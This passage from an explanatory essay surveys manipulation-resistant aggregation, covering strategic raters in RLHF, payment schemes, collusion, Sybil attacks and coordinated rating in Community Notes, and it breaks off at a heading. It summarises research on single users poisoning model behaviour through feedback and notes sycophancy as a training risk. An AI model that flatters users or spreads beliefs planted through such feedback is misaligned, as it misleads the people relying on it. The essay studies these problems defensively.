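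The limiter counts only a rating's immediate effect, so an attacker may still gain by misleading later predictions. It also treats all errors alike, so a resident could earn credit with accurate ratings of benches and flower beds and then use it to sway the result for the one car park he cares about. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, by Paul Christiano, describes a related protocol that protects every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes.

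The influence limiter works only if the right answer eventually becomes known. In a recommender system, this happens when the user rates the item. The council would have to ask some of the 990 residents it never surveyed, trust their answers, and compare them with the imputed values.

### A few trusted judgments

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) presents a method that doesn't need a long record for each rater. In its setting, a manager uses many raters to find the best items in a large collection. An unknown share *α* of the raters are reliable, and the rest may collude and know exactly how the method works. The reliable raters can be a minority, and some can be harsher than others as long as they rank items in roughly the same order.

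Reliable raters form one large group with similar opinions. If they make up a fifth of the total, there can be at most five separate groups that large, so the manager can rate a random selection of items and see which group agrees. Two raters will rarely have rated the same items, so the algorithm estimates a complete list of favourites for every rater at once, looking for lists that match the actual ratings and follow only a few common patterns. It then averages the lists that best fit the manager's own ratings. Every list has the same length, because otherwise a spammer who gave half of all items top marks would have more influence than an honest rater who praised only a tenth.

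If reliable raters are a minority, the manager's own ratings are necessary. Without them, liars could copy the reliable raters' pattern but shuffle the items, and no one could tell from the remaining ratings which group was genuine.

Suppose the manager wants the best fraction *β* of the items and accepts an average quality up to *ε* below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. If there are as many items as raters, the method succeeds with 99 percent probability if each rater judges on the order of

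1/(*βα*³*ε*⁴)

items and the manager judges on the order of

log(1/(*αβε*)) / (*βε*²).

Neither number grows with the size of the collection, but both can be large. With half the raters reliable, a target of the best tenth of items and *ε* = 0.1, the formulas give 800,000 items for each rater and about 5,300 for the manager, before multiplying by constants that the theorem doesn't specify. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number for raters is probably far from optimal, and they hope someone will prove a formula that gives about 700 here.

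The approach suits questions where the manager's judgment is a sensible standard, such as whether a translation is accurate. If the council used it to find out what residents want, the council would, through its own ratings, select the residents who agree with it.

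## Strategic raters in the training of language models

Companies that train language models face the council's problem on a much larger scale. They ask a limited number of people which responses they prefer, then offer the resulting model to everyone. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), respondents known as raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices and can then score any response. The company trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model is an inference model because it uses raters' choices to impute preferences to users who rated nothing.

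Theorists usually assume that a response's value to a rater is a weighted sum of its features, such as accuracy and warmth. If responses A and B are worth *a* and *b* to her, she chooses A with probability

e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

If response A is worth 1 more than response B to a rater, the rater chooses A 73 percent of the time, and if it is worth 3 more, 95 percent of the time. The reward model's estimate of how strongly raters feel therefore depends on how consistently they choose. A rater who slightly prefers warm responses can exaggerate that preference by choosing the warmer one every time.

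### One rater against ten

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model *k* raters who each judge *n* fixed pairs of responses. Raters care about how the final model behaves, and may answer as if they had different weights. The company wants the model that the raters value most on average, and the paper assumes that the raters are representative of the population. Users who rated nothing are represented only by raters who resemble them.

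The paper gives an example in which one rater gains by overstating a feature nobody cares about. With 11 raters, it could look like this:

| | Accuracy | Warmth | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 9.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Style B | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |

Ten raters care only about accuracy, and an eleventh, Ivy, cares only about warmth. Each gives that feature a weight of 1. If everyone answers honestly, style A is worth 99 in total and style B is worth 0.1, so the company trains the model to use style A. But if Ivy answers as if she gave emojis a weight of 10, style B appears to be worth 100, and the company chooses it. Ivy gains 0.1 and the others lose a total of 99.

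This lie would fail if the company scaled every rater's weights to the same overall strength, because style B would then appear to be worth only 10. Raters can exploit other methods in other ways. Suppose a company wants to choose the response that is best for its worst-off rater. Response A is worth 0.5 to each of two raters, while B is worth 0.75 to one and 0.375 to the other. The company should choose A, but the rater who prefers B can get it by pretending that A is worth nothing to him.

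### The impossibility proof

Kleine Buening and colleagues show how to turn any election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes a possible response to a single prompt, and each voter becomes a rater. A rater values her first choice at 1, her second at slightly less than 1, and the rest at almost nothing, with higher-ranked responses valued more. If a training method is strategyproof, then electing the candidate whose response it selects is a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule that doesn't use chance must either be a dictatorship or only pick from two fixed candidates.

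Both kinds of rule can do very badly. Suppose Ivy is the dictator, nobody else likes her first choice, and her second choice is everyone else's first. The rule picks her first choice, which is worth about 1 in total, when her second is worth almost *k*. If the rule can only pick from two responses, everyone may rank both near the bottom, and then either one is worth almost nothing.

With *k* raters, a strategyproof method can therefore guarantee no more than 1/*k* of the best possible social welfare, which is 10 percent for ten raters and 0.1 percent for 1,000. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the limit holds even when the company knows everyone's reported weights exactly. Strategyproof regression could guarantee much more because each respondent cared only about the prediction at her own point, whereas raters all share one model.

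The paper extends the bound to methods that use chance, but this part of the proof has a gap. It assumes that a rule which depends on only one rater always picks her favourite. Such a rule could also toss a coin between her top two choices, and she still couldn't gain by lying. In the proof's example, all raters have different favourites but share a second choice. The coin toss would pick this shared choice half the time and so achieve about half of the best possible welfare. A different example might still establish the bound.

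### The pessimistic median

To get around the impossibility result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the company can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The achievable combinations then form a box, or *hyperrectangle*. Their method, the *pessimistic median*, has three steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from her own comparisons, with a margin of error.
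2. Take the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, consider every set of medians that the margins of error allow.
3. Choose the model that has the highest value in the worst of these cases.

If the estimates are exact, the company provides as much as possible of any feature whose median weight is positive and as little as possible of any whose median weight is negative. This amounts to a majority vote on each feature, in which a weight of 10 counts no more than a weight of 1. A rater can't gain by exaggerating a weight, and reversing its sign can only move the median away from what she wants.

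Without the box, the strength of the weights matters again. Suppose a response can be either brief or detailed, but not both, and three raters have these weights:

| | Brevity | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | 4 | 5 |
| Kate | 6 | 1 |
| Liam | 2 | 3 |
| Median | 4 | 3 |

The company trains the model to be brief. Jack prefers detail, and if he answers as if he didn't care about brevity, the median for brevity falls to 2 and the company trains the model to be detailed instead. If responses could be both brief and detailed, the company would provide both and Jack would have no reason to lie.

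*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) reports a similar limit for groups that make several judgments. Median rules resist manipulation on each issue. But if the issues are interconnected, no rule can prevent manipulation while also always producing consistent judgments, treating everyone alike and meeting a neutrality condition.

In practice, the company only has estimates of the weights, so the method is approximately strategyproof. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with high probability a rater can gain at most

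*κ*√(*d*/*n*),

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of pairs she judges, and *κ* is larger if those pairs reveal less about the models the company might train. If she judges four times as many similar pairs, the bound halves. Her comparisons must be informative about every model the company could train, because a lie might lead to any of them.

The second bound limits how far social welfare falls short of the best possible. It has the form

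√(*d*/*k*) + *ck*√(*d*/*n*),

where *c* is larger if the raters' comparisons reveal less about the best model. The same bound holds if raters follow a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do, since such a strategy may exaggerate weights but never reverses their signs.

The second term grows with the number of raters, so if the company doubles that number, each rater must judge four times as many pairs to keep the term the same. With *c* = 1, the two terms are equal when *n* = *k*³, which for 100 raters means a million comparisons each. Far fewer may be enough in practice, because the formula gives only an upper limit.

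The first term is meant to cover the difference between the median and the mean. According to the proof, this difference vanishes as more raters join, for any distribution of their weights without heavy tails. That is false for lopsided distributions. If most raters mildly dislike a feature that the rest love, the median stays negative however many raters there are. The company would then minimise the feature even if it raises social welfare, just as a council using the median could reject a worthwhile park.

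### How realistic are the premises?

Whether it is reasonable to assume that raters represent the population depends on what the company hired them to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, finds that researchers give raters different roles, usually without defending or even distinguishing those roles. If raters are supposed to apply the company's written guidelines, there is no reason to maximise the raters' own welfare. If they are supposed to speak for the users, the company has to recruit people who resemble those users, because no aggregation rule can make up for a poor sample.

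In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a weighted sum of features describes people's preferences well. They used choices about kidney patients, food donations, self-driving cars and language models' responses. Adding the square of each feature clearly improved predictions only for the kidney choices, where leaving out the squares lowered welfare by about 1 percent of what was achievable. The other datasets may have had too few choices per person to detect more complicated preferences. The 2,387 people who compared language models' responses judged about 57 pairs each, which is also very few relative to the pessimistic median's bounds. The test also can't detect whether people care about features missing from the list.

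The assumption that features are independent is harder to defend. A model can't make every response both shorter and more thorough, and the pessimistic median's guarantee relies on features not conflicting in this way.

There is also little evidence that raters try to steer the models they help train. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, but the results of Kleine Buening and colleagues are purely mathematical. Paid raters who judge a few dozen pairs and don't know how the company will use their ratings have little chance of working out which false answers would serve their interests. Someone with a political or commercial interest in what a model tells millions of people has more reason to try.

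### When ordinary training is already strategyproof

Ordinary RLHF pools comparisons without tracking who made them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting model gives everyone the same expected benefit as a lottery that draws a rater at random for each pair of responses and follows her choice. The result assumes that values are weighted sums of features and that the mix of prompts is the same in use as in training.

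Suppose Ivy and the other ten raters always choose the style they prefer. The model then uses style B one time in 11. Ivy already chooses B every time, so she can't raise that share. Ordinary RLHF is therefore strategyproof if raters always choose the response they prefer.

The usual formula assumes that honest raters sometimes choose the response they like less. If they do, a rater can gain by choosing her favourite more consistently than the formula predicts from her true weights. Whether this counts as lying is debatable, because someone who slightly prefers A and chooses it every time has truthfully said which response she prefers.

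The lottery result also requires the model to keep varying its responses, but a company might always use the response with the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes research showing that RLHF implicitly uses the *Borda count*, a voting rule under which an option earns a point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. Raters can gain under this rule by misreporting their preferences, for example by ranking their favourite's strongest rival last.

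A lottery that follows a random rater's choice ignores how strongly people feel. If a few people strongly prefer one response and most mildly prefer another, the lottery can lose almost all of the achievable welfare. It can do even worse than 1/*k*, because Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to choosing responses at random, so some people's losses can cancel out other people's gains. In their four datasets, however, the lottery lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, and it lost less where majorities were larger. Some of the people who compared language models' responses would have been better off with responses chosen at random than with the lottery, but some would also have been better off that way than under the model that maximised total welfare.

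### Charging groups for their influence

Payments can make honesty compatible with maximising the raters' total welfare. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups that share the cost of training one model, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its size and how much it values each possible response. The company training the model then maximises the groups' total value minus a penalty for changing the original model too much.

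Putting all the groups' scores on a common scale doesn't make the groups report honestly. If a group places some value on every response and likes some more than others, it can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite. The model will then produce that response less often and the group's favourites more often.

The solution is a version of Clarke's charge. Each group pays

(welfare of the others if the company trains without this group) − (welfare of the others under the actual model),

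where both figures include the penalty for changing the original model. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, and an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it. If the company's estimates of the groups' scores are off by at most *ε*, a group with *w* members can gain at most 2*wε* by misreporting its scores. With an error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a group of ten can gain at most 1, while the most any model could be worth to it is 10.

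Sun and colleagues tested the charges on versions of Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023. One simulated group wanted harmless responses and another wanted funny ones. Without charges, a group could get a model that suited it better by overstating its size or exaggerating how much it disagreed with the other group. With charges, honesty was best in every case they reported. To save computing time, they chose from a fixed set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report.

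Calculating exact charges requires an extra training run for each group, which would be far too expensive with thousands of individual raters. The company could instead reuse versions of the model saved during the main run, but this weakens the guarantee of honesty. It could also stop the extra runs early, which preserves honesty, but it might then have to pay some groups.

The charges suit customers buying a shared model better than they suit raters, who expect to be paid. The charges are also based only on the welfare of groups that submit a report. If the company included its estimate of other users' welfare, a group could lower its own charge by changing that estimate, as Ella could in the town. Peer prediction would pay raters instead of charging them, but the bonus would have to exceed whatever they could gain by changing the model.

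### Track records and corrupted data

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give more weight to raters who have been accurate in the past. Each rater states the probability that one response is better than another. The company later learns from customers which response really was better, and multiplies the rater's weight by

1 − *α* × (average squared error),

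where *α* sets how quickly weights change. With 100 raters and 100 rounds, their formula sets *α* at about 0.2. A rater who thinks the probability is 70 percent expects to lose 4.2 percent of her weight if she says so, and 6 percent if she says 100 percent. As the number of rounds grows, the guaranteed average gap between the weighted forecast and the best single rater's shrinks towards zero. A plain average doesn't have this guarantee.

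The result assumes that raters only want as much weight as possible and don't care what the model does. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real raters are more likely to care about the model's behaviour. As with the influence limiter, someone could gain weight on questions they don't care about and use it on one they do. The rule also rewards predictions of what customers will like, so a rater with unusual tastes does best to hide them.

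Whether the median protects against strategic answers also depends on the raters' goals. Hao and Duan find that it doesn't in their model, because raters want the company to pick their own answer and so try to converge on the same number. The pessimistic median is instead based on the assumption that raters want a language model they like.

Another approach treats some of the data as corrupted, whatever the reason. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite work by Mandal and colleagues in which an adversary may change both the responses and the choices in a limited fraction of the data. Two other methods protect only against reversed choices. All of these methods could help against saboteurs, but they require most of the data to be sound. If every rater exaggerates a little, there may be no honest majority to rely on. A method that discards unusual answers could also discard honest answers from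 a minority.

### Feedback from ordinary users

Most research on rater incentives assumes a pool of professionals under contract, according to *Users as Annotators* (2025). The paper instead filters and weights feedback from unvetted users, judging its quality using known differences in performance between models. This method is better suited to catching careless users than strategic ones.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that feedback from a single ordinary user could lastingly change a model's behaviour for all users, including what it stated as fact. They used simulated feedback on models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and did not test a deployed service.

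Hillel and colleagues report that providers often collect feedback from ordinary users as well as paid raters, and periodically update their models with it. They cite a 2025 disclosure by OpenAI in connection with one risk of such training, *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. But they give no figures for how much weight this feedback gets or how much of it providers filter out, and without those figures an outsider can't calculate one user's influence on a deployed model.

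## Groups that answer together

In most of the examples so far, a single person lies. A group can also agree on answers that no member would have reason to give alone.

Suppose 20 survey forms come back, each saying that the park is worth $100 to the person who filled it in. They may have come from parents who never discussed the survey and do value the park that much. They may have come from members of a football club who agreed in a group chat to write $100, although the park is worth only $5 to each of them. Or one resident may have filled in all 20 forms under different names.

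The football club is *brigading*, which here means that a group coordinates its answers to push the result its way. IFTAS's *Brigading*, a guide from a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, also applies the word to votes and reviews, whereas Meta reserves it for harassment. The resident with 20 forms is using *false identities*, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The parents answer sincerely and happen to agree, so a good rule should count their answers. A rule is *coalition-proof* if no group can gain by agreeing to misreport.

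### How two people can escape Clarke's charges

Under Clarke's scheme, a respondent pays only if their answer changes the decision, and nobody can gain by lying on their own. Suppose eight of the ten respondents value the park at −$60 in total, and the other two, Mona and Nick, value it at $5 each. If everyone is honest, the total is −$50 and the council doesn't build the park.

If Mona and Nick each write $100, the total is $140 and the council builds the park. Removing either answer alone would still leave $40, so neither person changes the decision and neither pays. Mona couldn't get this result by herself, because if she wrote $100 and Nick wrote $5, the council would build the park but charge her $55. When both lie, each lie saves the other person from paying and costs the liar nothing.

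They gain $5 each and the other eight lose a total of $60, so the sample loses $50. If the honest answers predict what the rest of the town wants, the 990 unsampled people also lose $4,500 under the earlier pooling formula with a prior guess of zero and *k* = 1. The town's total loss is then about $4,550.

Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, proved that no adjustment to the payments can fix this. If a rule always chooses the option with the highest total value and is strategyproof for individuals, some pair can gain by colluding. The same is true of groups of three, or of any other fixed size. The council can solve the problem only if it knows in advance who is colluding with whom, and can then treat each group as a single respondent.

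Mona and Nick risk misjudging the other answers. If the other eight add up to −$150, the council still builds the park, but Mona and Nick each pay $50 for something worth $5 to them. Green and Laffont also show that as the number of participants grows, it becomes very unlikely that any group smaller than the sixth root of that number can gain more than a trivial amount per member. With a million participants, this result covers only groups of fewer than ten.

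They expected larger groups to fail for other reasons: each member would leave the lying to the others, gross exaggeration would be easy to spot, and outsiders could infiltrate the group. This argument is informal, and organising a group is much easier now than it was in 1979.

Bierbrauer (2009) points out in *Optimal Income Taxation and Public Goods Provision in a Large Economy* that no single answer can affect the decision in a large population, so each person may as well be honest, but like-minded people can still mislead the government together.

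### Why coalition-proof rules can only count heads

People can collude without giving extreme answers. In an example from *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2015), ten people consider a project that costs $4 each. Seven of them value it at $3 and three at $10, so it is worth $51 in total and costs $40. Under a version of Clarke's scheme, the project goes ahead and everyone pays $4.

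The seven each lose $1 if the project goes ahead, and none of them can stop it alone. If they all write 0, the reported total falls to $30, the project doesn't go ahead and nobody pays. Five of them writing 0 would have the same effect. Four could also stop the project, but each would then owe $3.

Bierbrauer and Hellwig ask which rules are safe against such groups. They assume that:

- there is one project, which either goes ahead or doesn't, and the payments must cover its cost;
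- a person's benefit is the project's value to that person minus the payment;
- the rule treats everyone alike;
- honesty is best for each person whatever they believe about the others, so the council doesn't need to know those beliefs;
- the rule is coalition-proof.

Their definition of coalition-proofness covers only groups whose members keep to their agreement voluntarily. At least one member must gain and none can lose. No member can do better by abandoning their agreed answer, given everyone else's answers. No smaller group within the coalition can gain by breaking away, unless that smaller group would be unstable in the same way. Members can't pay one another. Mona and Nick's agreement meets all these conditions. Green and Laffont's definition is broader because it allows groups to enforce their agreements and considers only the members' total gain.

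Even with this narrow definition, the rule can't take account of how strongly people feel. The proof has two steps.

The first shows that everyone must pay the same. Suppose the council doesn't build. If Mona lowers her answer to zero, the decision stays the same, and so must her payment, because otherwise she would sometimes have a reason to lie. Nick's payment can't change either, because otherwise Mona could give whichever answer made his bill smaller, at no cost to herself. If everyone then lowers their answer to zero, one at a time, no payment changes. By the end everyone has given the same answer and so pays the same amount, which means they must have paid the same amount at the start. If the council does build, the same argument works with answers raised to the maximum.

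That leaves only two possible bills, one with the park and one without it. People support the park if it is worth more to them than the difference between the bills, and the theorem assumes that nobody is exactly indifferent. Suppose two sets of answers contain equally many supporters, but the council builds only in the second case. If replacing the supporters' answers in the first set with those from the second makes the council build, the supporters in the first case could have got the park by lying together. If it doesn't, the opponents' answers must make the difference, so the opponents in the second case could have stopped the park by lying together. Either way, the rule isn't coalition-proof.

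The council can therefore do no more than ask who is in favour and build if the number reaches a threshold. Bierbrauer and Hellwig also prove the converse, that every such voting rule is coalition-proof under a mild restriction on people's beliefs. If coalition members could pay one another, measuring strength of feeling would still fail, but voting might no longer be coalition-proof.

Suppose three of the ten people value the project at $10 each, and the other seven either all value it at $3 or all value it at nothing. With equal cost shares, three people support the project in both cases, so the decision must be the same. But the project is worth $11 more than it costs in the first case and $10 less in the second, so the council must either forgo the gain or accept the loss.

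Prior knowledge can reduce such losses. In the earlier example, where six residents would lose $10 each and four would gain $40 each, a threshold of four gives the right answer. The council could justify that threshold if it knew beforehand that supporters tend to feel more strongly than opponents. Rewards that use correlations between people's values could also help, but Bierbrauer and Hellwig rule them out by requiring honesty to be best whatever people believe. Some economists consider that requirement too strict.

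### One person answering as many

Counting answers works only if each one comes from a different person. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that without a central authority to certify identities, false identities are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

A rule can make false identities useless only by ignoring almost everything people say. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) considers rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, and that let nobody gain by casting extra votes or staying away. With two options, such a rule can follow the votes only when they are unanimous and must otherwise toss a coin, even if 999 residents want the park and one doesn't.

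The reason is easiest to see if people can only repeat their own honest answer, a case Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) analyse in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*. A second copy of Mona's answer can't improve the result for her, or she would have a reason to send one. It can't make the result worse for her either, or a real neighbour with identical views would regret taking part. So if she is never indifferent between two different results, the copy can't change the result, which therefore can't depend on how many people gave the same answer.

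Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a similar result for choosing a set of projects when people's opinion of each project doesn't depend on which others go ahead. If the rule must also be strategyproof and allow any set to be chosen, each project needs either one person's vote or everyone's vote to go ahead.

These results assume that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, show that much better rules exist if each extra vote has a cost. With two options, the best such rule picks the majority's choice with a probability that approaches 1 as the population grows. Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer (2012) study elections where measures such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, reduce false identities but don't eliminate them.

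### Telling a brigade from a sincere minority

The council might hope to spot the football club by its answers and discard them. The following argument suggests that it can't do so reliably:

1. A rule that uses only the answers must treat identical sets of answers identically.
2. A brigade can give exactly the answers that a sincere minority would give.
3. So the rule must treat the brigade and the sincere minority identically.
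4. The council should count the minority's answers but not the brigade's.
5. So the rule gets at least one of the two cases wrong.

A construction in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) gives the size of the error. In the town's case, suppose eight respondents answer $0, one answers $90 and one answers −$90. The council knows that exactly one of the ten is lying, but not which one. The honest average is $10 if the liar wrote −$90, and −$10 if the liar wrote $90. Any estimate is therefore at least $10 off in one of these cases, and using a randomized rule doesn't help.

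The possible error grows as honest people disagree more. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) found this in tests where several auditors checked an AI model for bias. Two standard robust methods failed as the honest auditors' test questions became more varied, because liars could then move the result from one honest value to another much further away. The paper's own method still worked well. But those auditors were all estimating the same quantity, whereas residents may disagree because they want different things.

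Premise 2 is the easiest to question. If a brigade submits 20 identical forms within a minute, a council that knows how people usually answer would be right to suspect it. But members can vary their answers, and a council that discards unusual patterns will sometimes discard honest answers. With few respondents, even an honest mistake can look like a minority opinion. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies posts that three people each labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. When two agree and the third differs, the labels alone can't show whether the third person has different standards or misread the post.

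Lipschitz resilience limits the harm without identifying anyone, but it limits the influence of the parents as much as that of the football club. The council needs information besides the answers to treat the two groups differently.

**Verified identity** deals with the resident who sent 20 forms. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate false identities completely, but someone has to check that each person has only one identity, usually by hand or in person, and cancel identities that are lost or stolen. This is easier for a council with a register of residents than for a website, but Mona, Nick and the football club would all pass the check.

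**Past behaviour** can expose repeat offenders, but *SybilGuard* (2008) warns that false identities can behave well at first and later do more harm than their earlier contributions did good. The influence limiter guards against this only where the right answers eventually become known. Community Notes, X's crowd-sourced fact-checking system, has the same weakness because it infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes both attacks that exploit this and a filter that X added in response.

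**Outside evidence**, such as messages from the group chat, can show that people coordinated. IFTAS advises moderators to look for signs of coordination instead of judging by how many people express similar views. Facebook's *Brigading & Mass Harassment* (2021), a presentation on proposed rules, concedes that there was no broadly accepted way to detect or measure brigading. Outside experts told the company that organised and spontaneous behaviour can overlap. Coordination also isn't proof of dishonesty. If the parents' association emails its members a reminder about the survey, they may still answer truthfully. A message telling people to write $100 whatever they think is much better evidence of dishonesty.

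### Selecting respondents at random

Random selection stops a group from choosing how many of its members answer, though it doesn't reveal who is lying. In 1977, Green and Laffont suggested that it would also make collusion more expensive, because colluders would have trouble finding each other. As the population grows, the best sample becomes a smaller share of it, so searching for a partner eventually costs more than the colluders could gain by lying, provided that the council won't believe answers above some limit.

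On average, the number of group members in the sample is

(size of the group) × (share of the population that the council asks).

When the council asks ten of the town's 1,000 residents, a group needs 200 members to have two in the sample on average. It needs slightly fewer for a better than even chance of having at least two:

| Respondents | Share of the town | Members needed for a better than even chance of at least two |
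|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 163 |
| 50 | 5% | 34 |
| 100 | 10% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 2 |

Members don't have to find each other if they agree in advance to write $100 whenever the council asks them. But under Clarke's charges, members tend to abandon such a plan. In a group of 163, a member who is sampled has about a 20 percent chance of being the only one from the group. If the other answers then add up to −$60, she pays $60 for a park worth $5 to her. If another member is sampled and follows the plan, she gets the park for free even if she writes $5. She therefore does better to write her honest $5 and let someone else take the risk. Mona and Nick avoided this problem because each knew that the other would answer.

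In a survey without charges, members risk nothing by following the plan, and random selection protects the council only by limiting their share of the sample. Suppose the council surveys 1,000 people in a city of a million, accepts no answer above $100 and builds if the average answer is at least zero. If honest respondents average −$7.50, the group needs 70 of the 1,000 respondents to answer $100. If anyone could take the survey, 70 members would be enough. With random selection, the group needs about 70,000 members to have an average of 70 in the sample.

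This protection requires a reliable list of residents, since someone who appears on it 20 times is 20 times as likely to be picked. It also requires people to respond. Suppose the members of a group of 10,000, or 1 percent of the city, all agree to answer if invited, while only 5 percent of other invited residents answer. If the council keeps sending invitations until it has 1,000 answers, about 17 percent will come from the group, more than twice the share it needs. Weighting the answers by age or housing won't correct this if the members are similar to their neighbours in age and housing.

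## Coordinated rating in Community Notes and on model leaderboards

Random selection can limit how many members of a group answer a survey, but online platforms usually let people choose what they rate. In X's Community Notes, contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate these notes. The system's main protection is that X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other support it. The raters are the respondents, and the decision whether to display a note also affects the unsampled people who see the post.

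By January 2025, contributors had submitted about 127 million ratings on 1.85 million notes, and 7.9 percent of the notes had "Helpful" status, according to *Gaming Consensus*. Meta uses the same kind of algorithm.

### How a note gets its score

A rating counts as 1 for "Helpful", 0.5 for "Somewhat Helpful" and 0 for "Not Helpful". The algorithm, known as *matrix factorization*, assumes that the rating person *u* gives note *n* is roughly

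*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

- *μ* is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency compared with other raters.
- *i*ₙ is the note's score.
- *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and *f*ₙ is the note's. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The algorithm fits all these numbers together, minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. It uses no labels for who is on the left or the right. Raters who tend to rate notes alike get similar viewpoint values, and in practice the scale mostly follows political orientation. To be displayed, a note needs a score above 0.40 and must pass some further checks.

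Once each rater's viewpoint and leniency are fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line. The horizontal axis shows each rater's viewpoint, and the vertical axis shows the rating minus both *μ* and the rater's leniency. The slope of the line is the note's viewpoint, and its height at viewpoint zero is the note's score. For an average rater, *μ* and leniency are each about 0.17, so "Helpful" counts as 0.66 and "Not Helpful" as −0.34.

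Suppose 90 raters with a viewpoint of 0.5 call a note helpful, and ten with a viewpoint of −0.5 call it unhelpful. If we ignore the penalties, the line passes through both groups with a slope of 1, and its height at zero, which is the note's score, is 0.16. The note fails even though 90 percent of its ratings are favourable. If the other ten raters had also called it helpful, the line would be flat and the score would be 0.66.

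If only the first 90 people rate the note, many lines fit their ratings equally well, and the algorithm picks the one with the smallest total penalty. The penalty on the score is five times the penalty on the viewpoint, so the algorithm attributes most of the support to a shared viewpoint. The score then can't exceed about 0.29, however many people with that viewpoint call the note helpful.

The penalties also hold down the scores of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that every note in effect starts with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. If average raters, evenly split between the two sides, all call a note helpful, it takes 14 of them for its score to reach 0.40.

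The same equation can predict how every person would rate every note, and recommender systems use it that way. In the first example, it predicts a 1 from people at 0.5 and a 0 from people at −0.5. If 90 percent of X's users were at 0.5 and the rest at −0.5, the average predicted rating would be 0.9. Community Notes uses only the note's score instead of averaging these predictions. The score doesn't depend on how many users are on each side, so it measures agreement across a divide rather than estimating what most users want.

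### Feigned disagreement

The algorithm infers a rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so someone who controls several accounts can make them appear to hold different viewpoints by rating notes differently from each one. If these accounts then support the same note, the algorithm treats their support as broad agreement.

*Gaming Consensus*, a July 2026 paper from Stanford University and X, tested this in a simulation rather than on the live platform. The researchers added 100 simulated accounts to real ratings data, and the algorithm assigned these accounts viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4. For each note less than two weeks old, they then estimated how many extra ratings would raise its score above 0.40.

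| Notes with a starting score | Need fewer than 10 ratings, viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Need fewer than 10 ratings, viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 ("Not Helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all undisplayed) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main estimate is that coordinated ratings could raise 10.7 percent of notes scoring below the median above the display threshold, but only if the accounts had more extreme viewpoints than the simulated accounts reached. With the viewpoints they did reach, the figure is 7.0 percent. Most of the vulnerable notes were already fairly close to the threshold, and the lowest-scoring notes could not be raised above it. A handful of ratings could also push many displayed notes below the threshold.

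The researchers estimate that manipulating one note would cost $30.50, without accounting for X's other safeguards. This covers a month's phone service for ten accounts at $3 each and ten ratings at 5 cents of labour each. It excludes the time needed to build up the accounts' records, which could easily cost more than the ten final ratings. But an attacker could spread the cost over many notes by reusing the accounts.

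### Why a "Not Helpful" rating can raise a score

Suppose 50 average raters, all with a viewpoint of −0.5, call a note helpful. With the penalties included, its score is about 0.27. A more extreme member of the same camp, at −1, then rates it. The score rises to 0.28 if he calls the note helpful, but to 0.33 if he calls it unhelpful.

The 50 earlier ratings hold the line roughly in place at −0.5. His low rating pulls the line down at −1, which tilts it up at zero, where its height is the note's score. The note now looks less like one that appeals only to his camp. The resident who lived far from the park had a similar effect on the council's regression line.

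This can happen only if the existing raters have very similar viewpoints and the new rater is further out in the same direction. *Gaming Consensus* describes such cases as rare.

A "Helpful" rating can also lower a score. Laprevotte points out that praise from a very lenient rater carries little information but still adds to the number of ratings the algorithm averages. Suppose a note has 20 ratings and a score of exactly 0.40. If the algorithm predicts a rating of 0.7 from a new rater's leniency alone, that rater's "Helpful" counts as only 0.3 and the score falls to about 0.397, so an honest supporter can cause the note to fail.

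### The defences and what they cost

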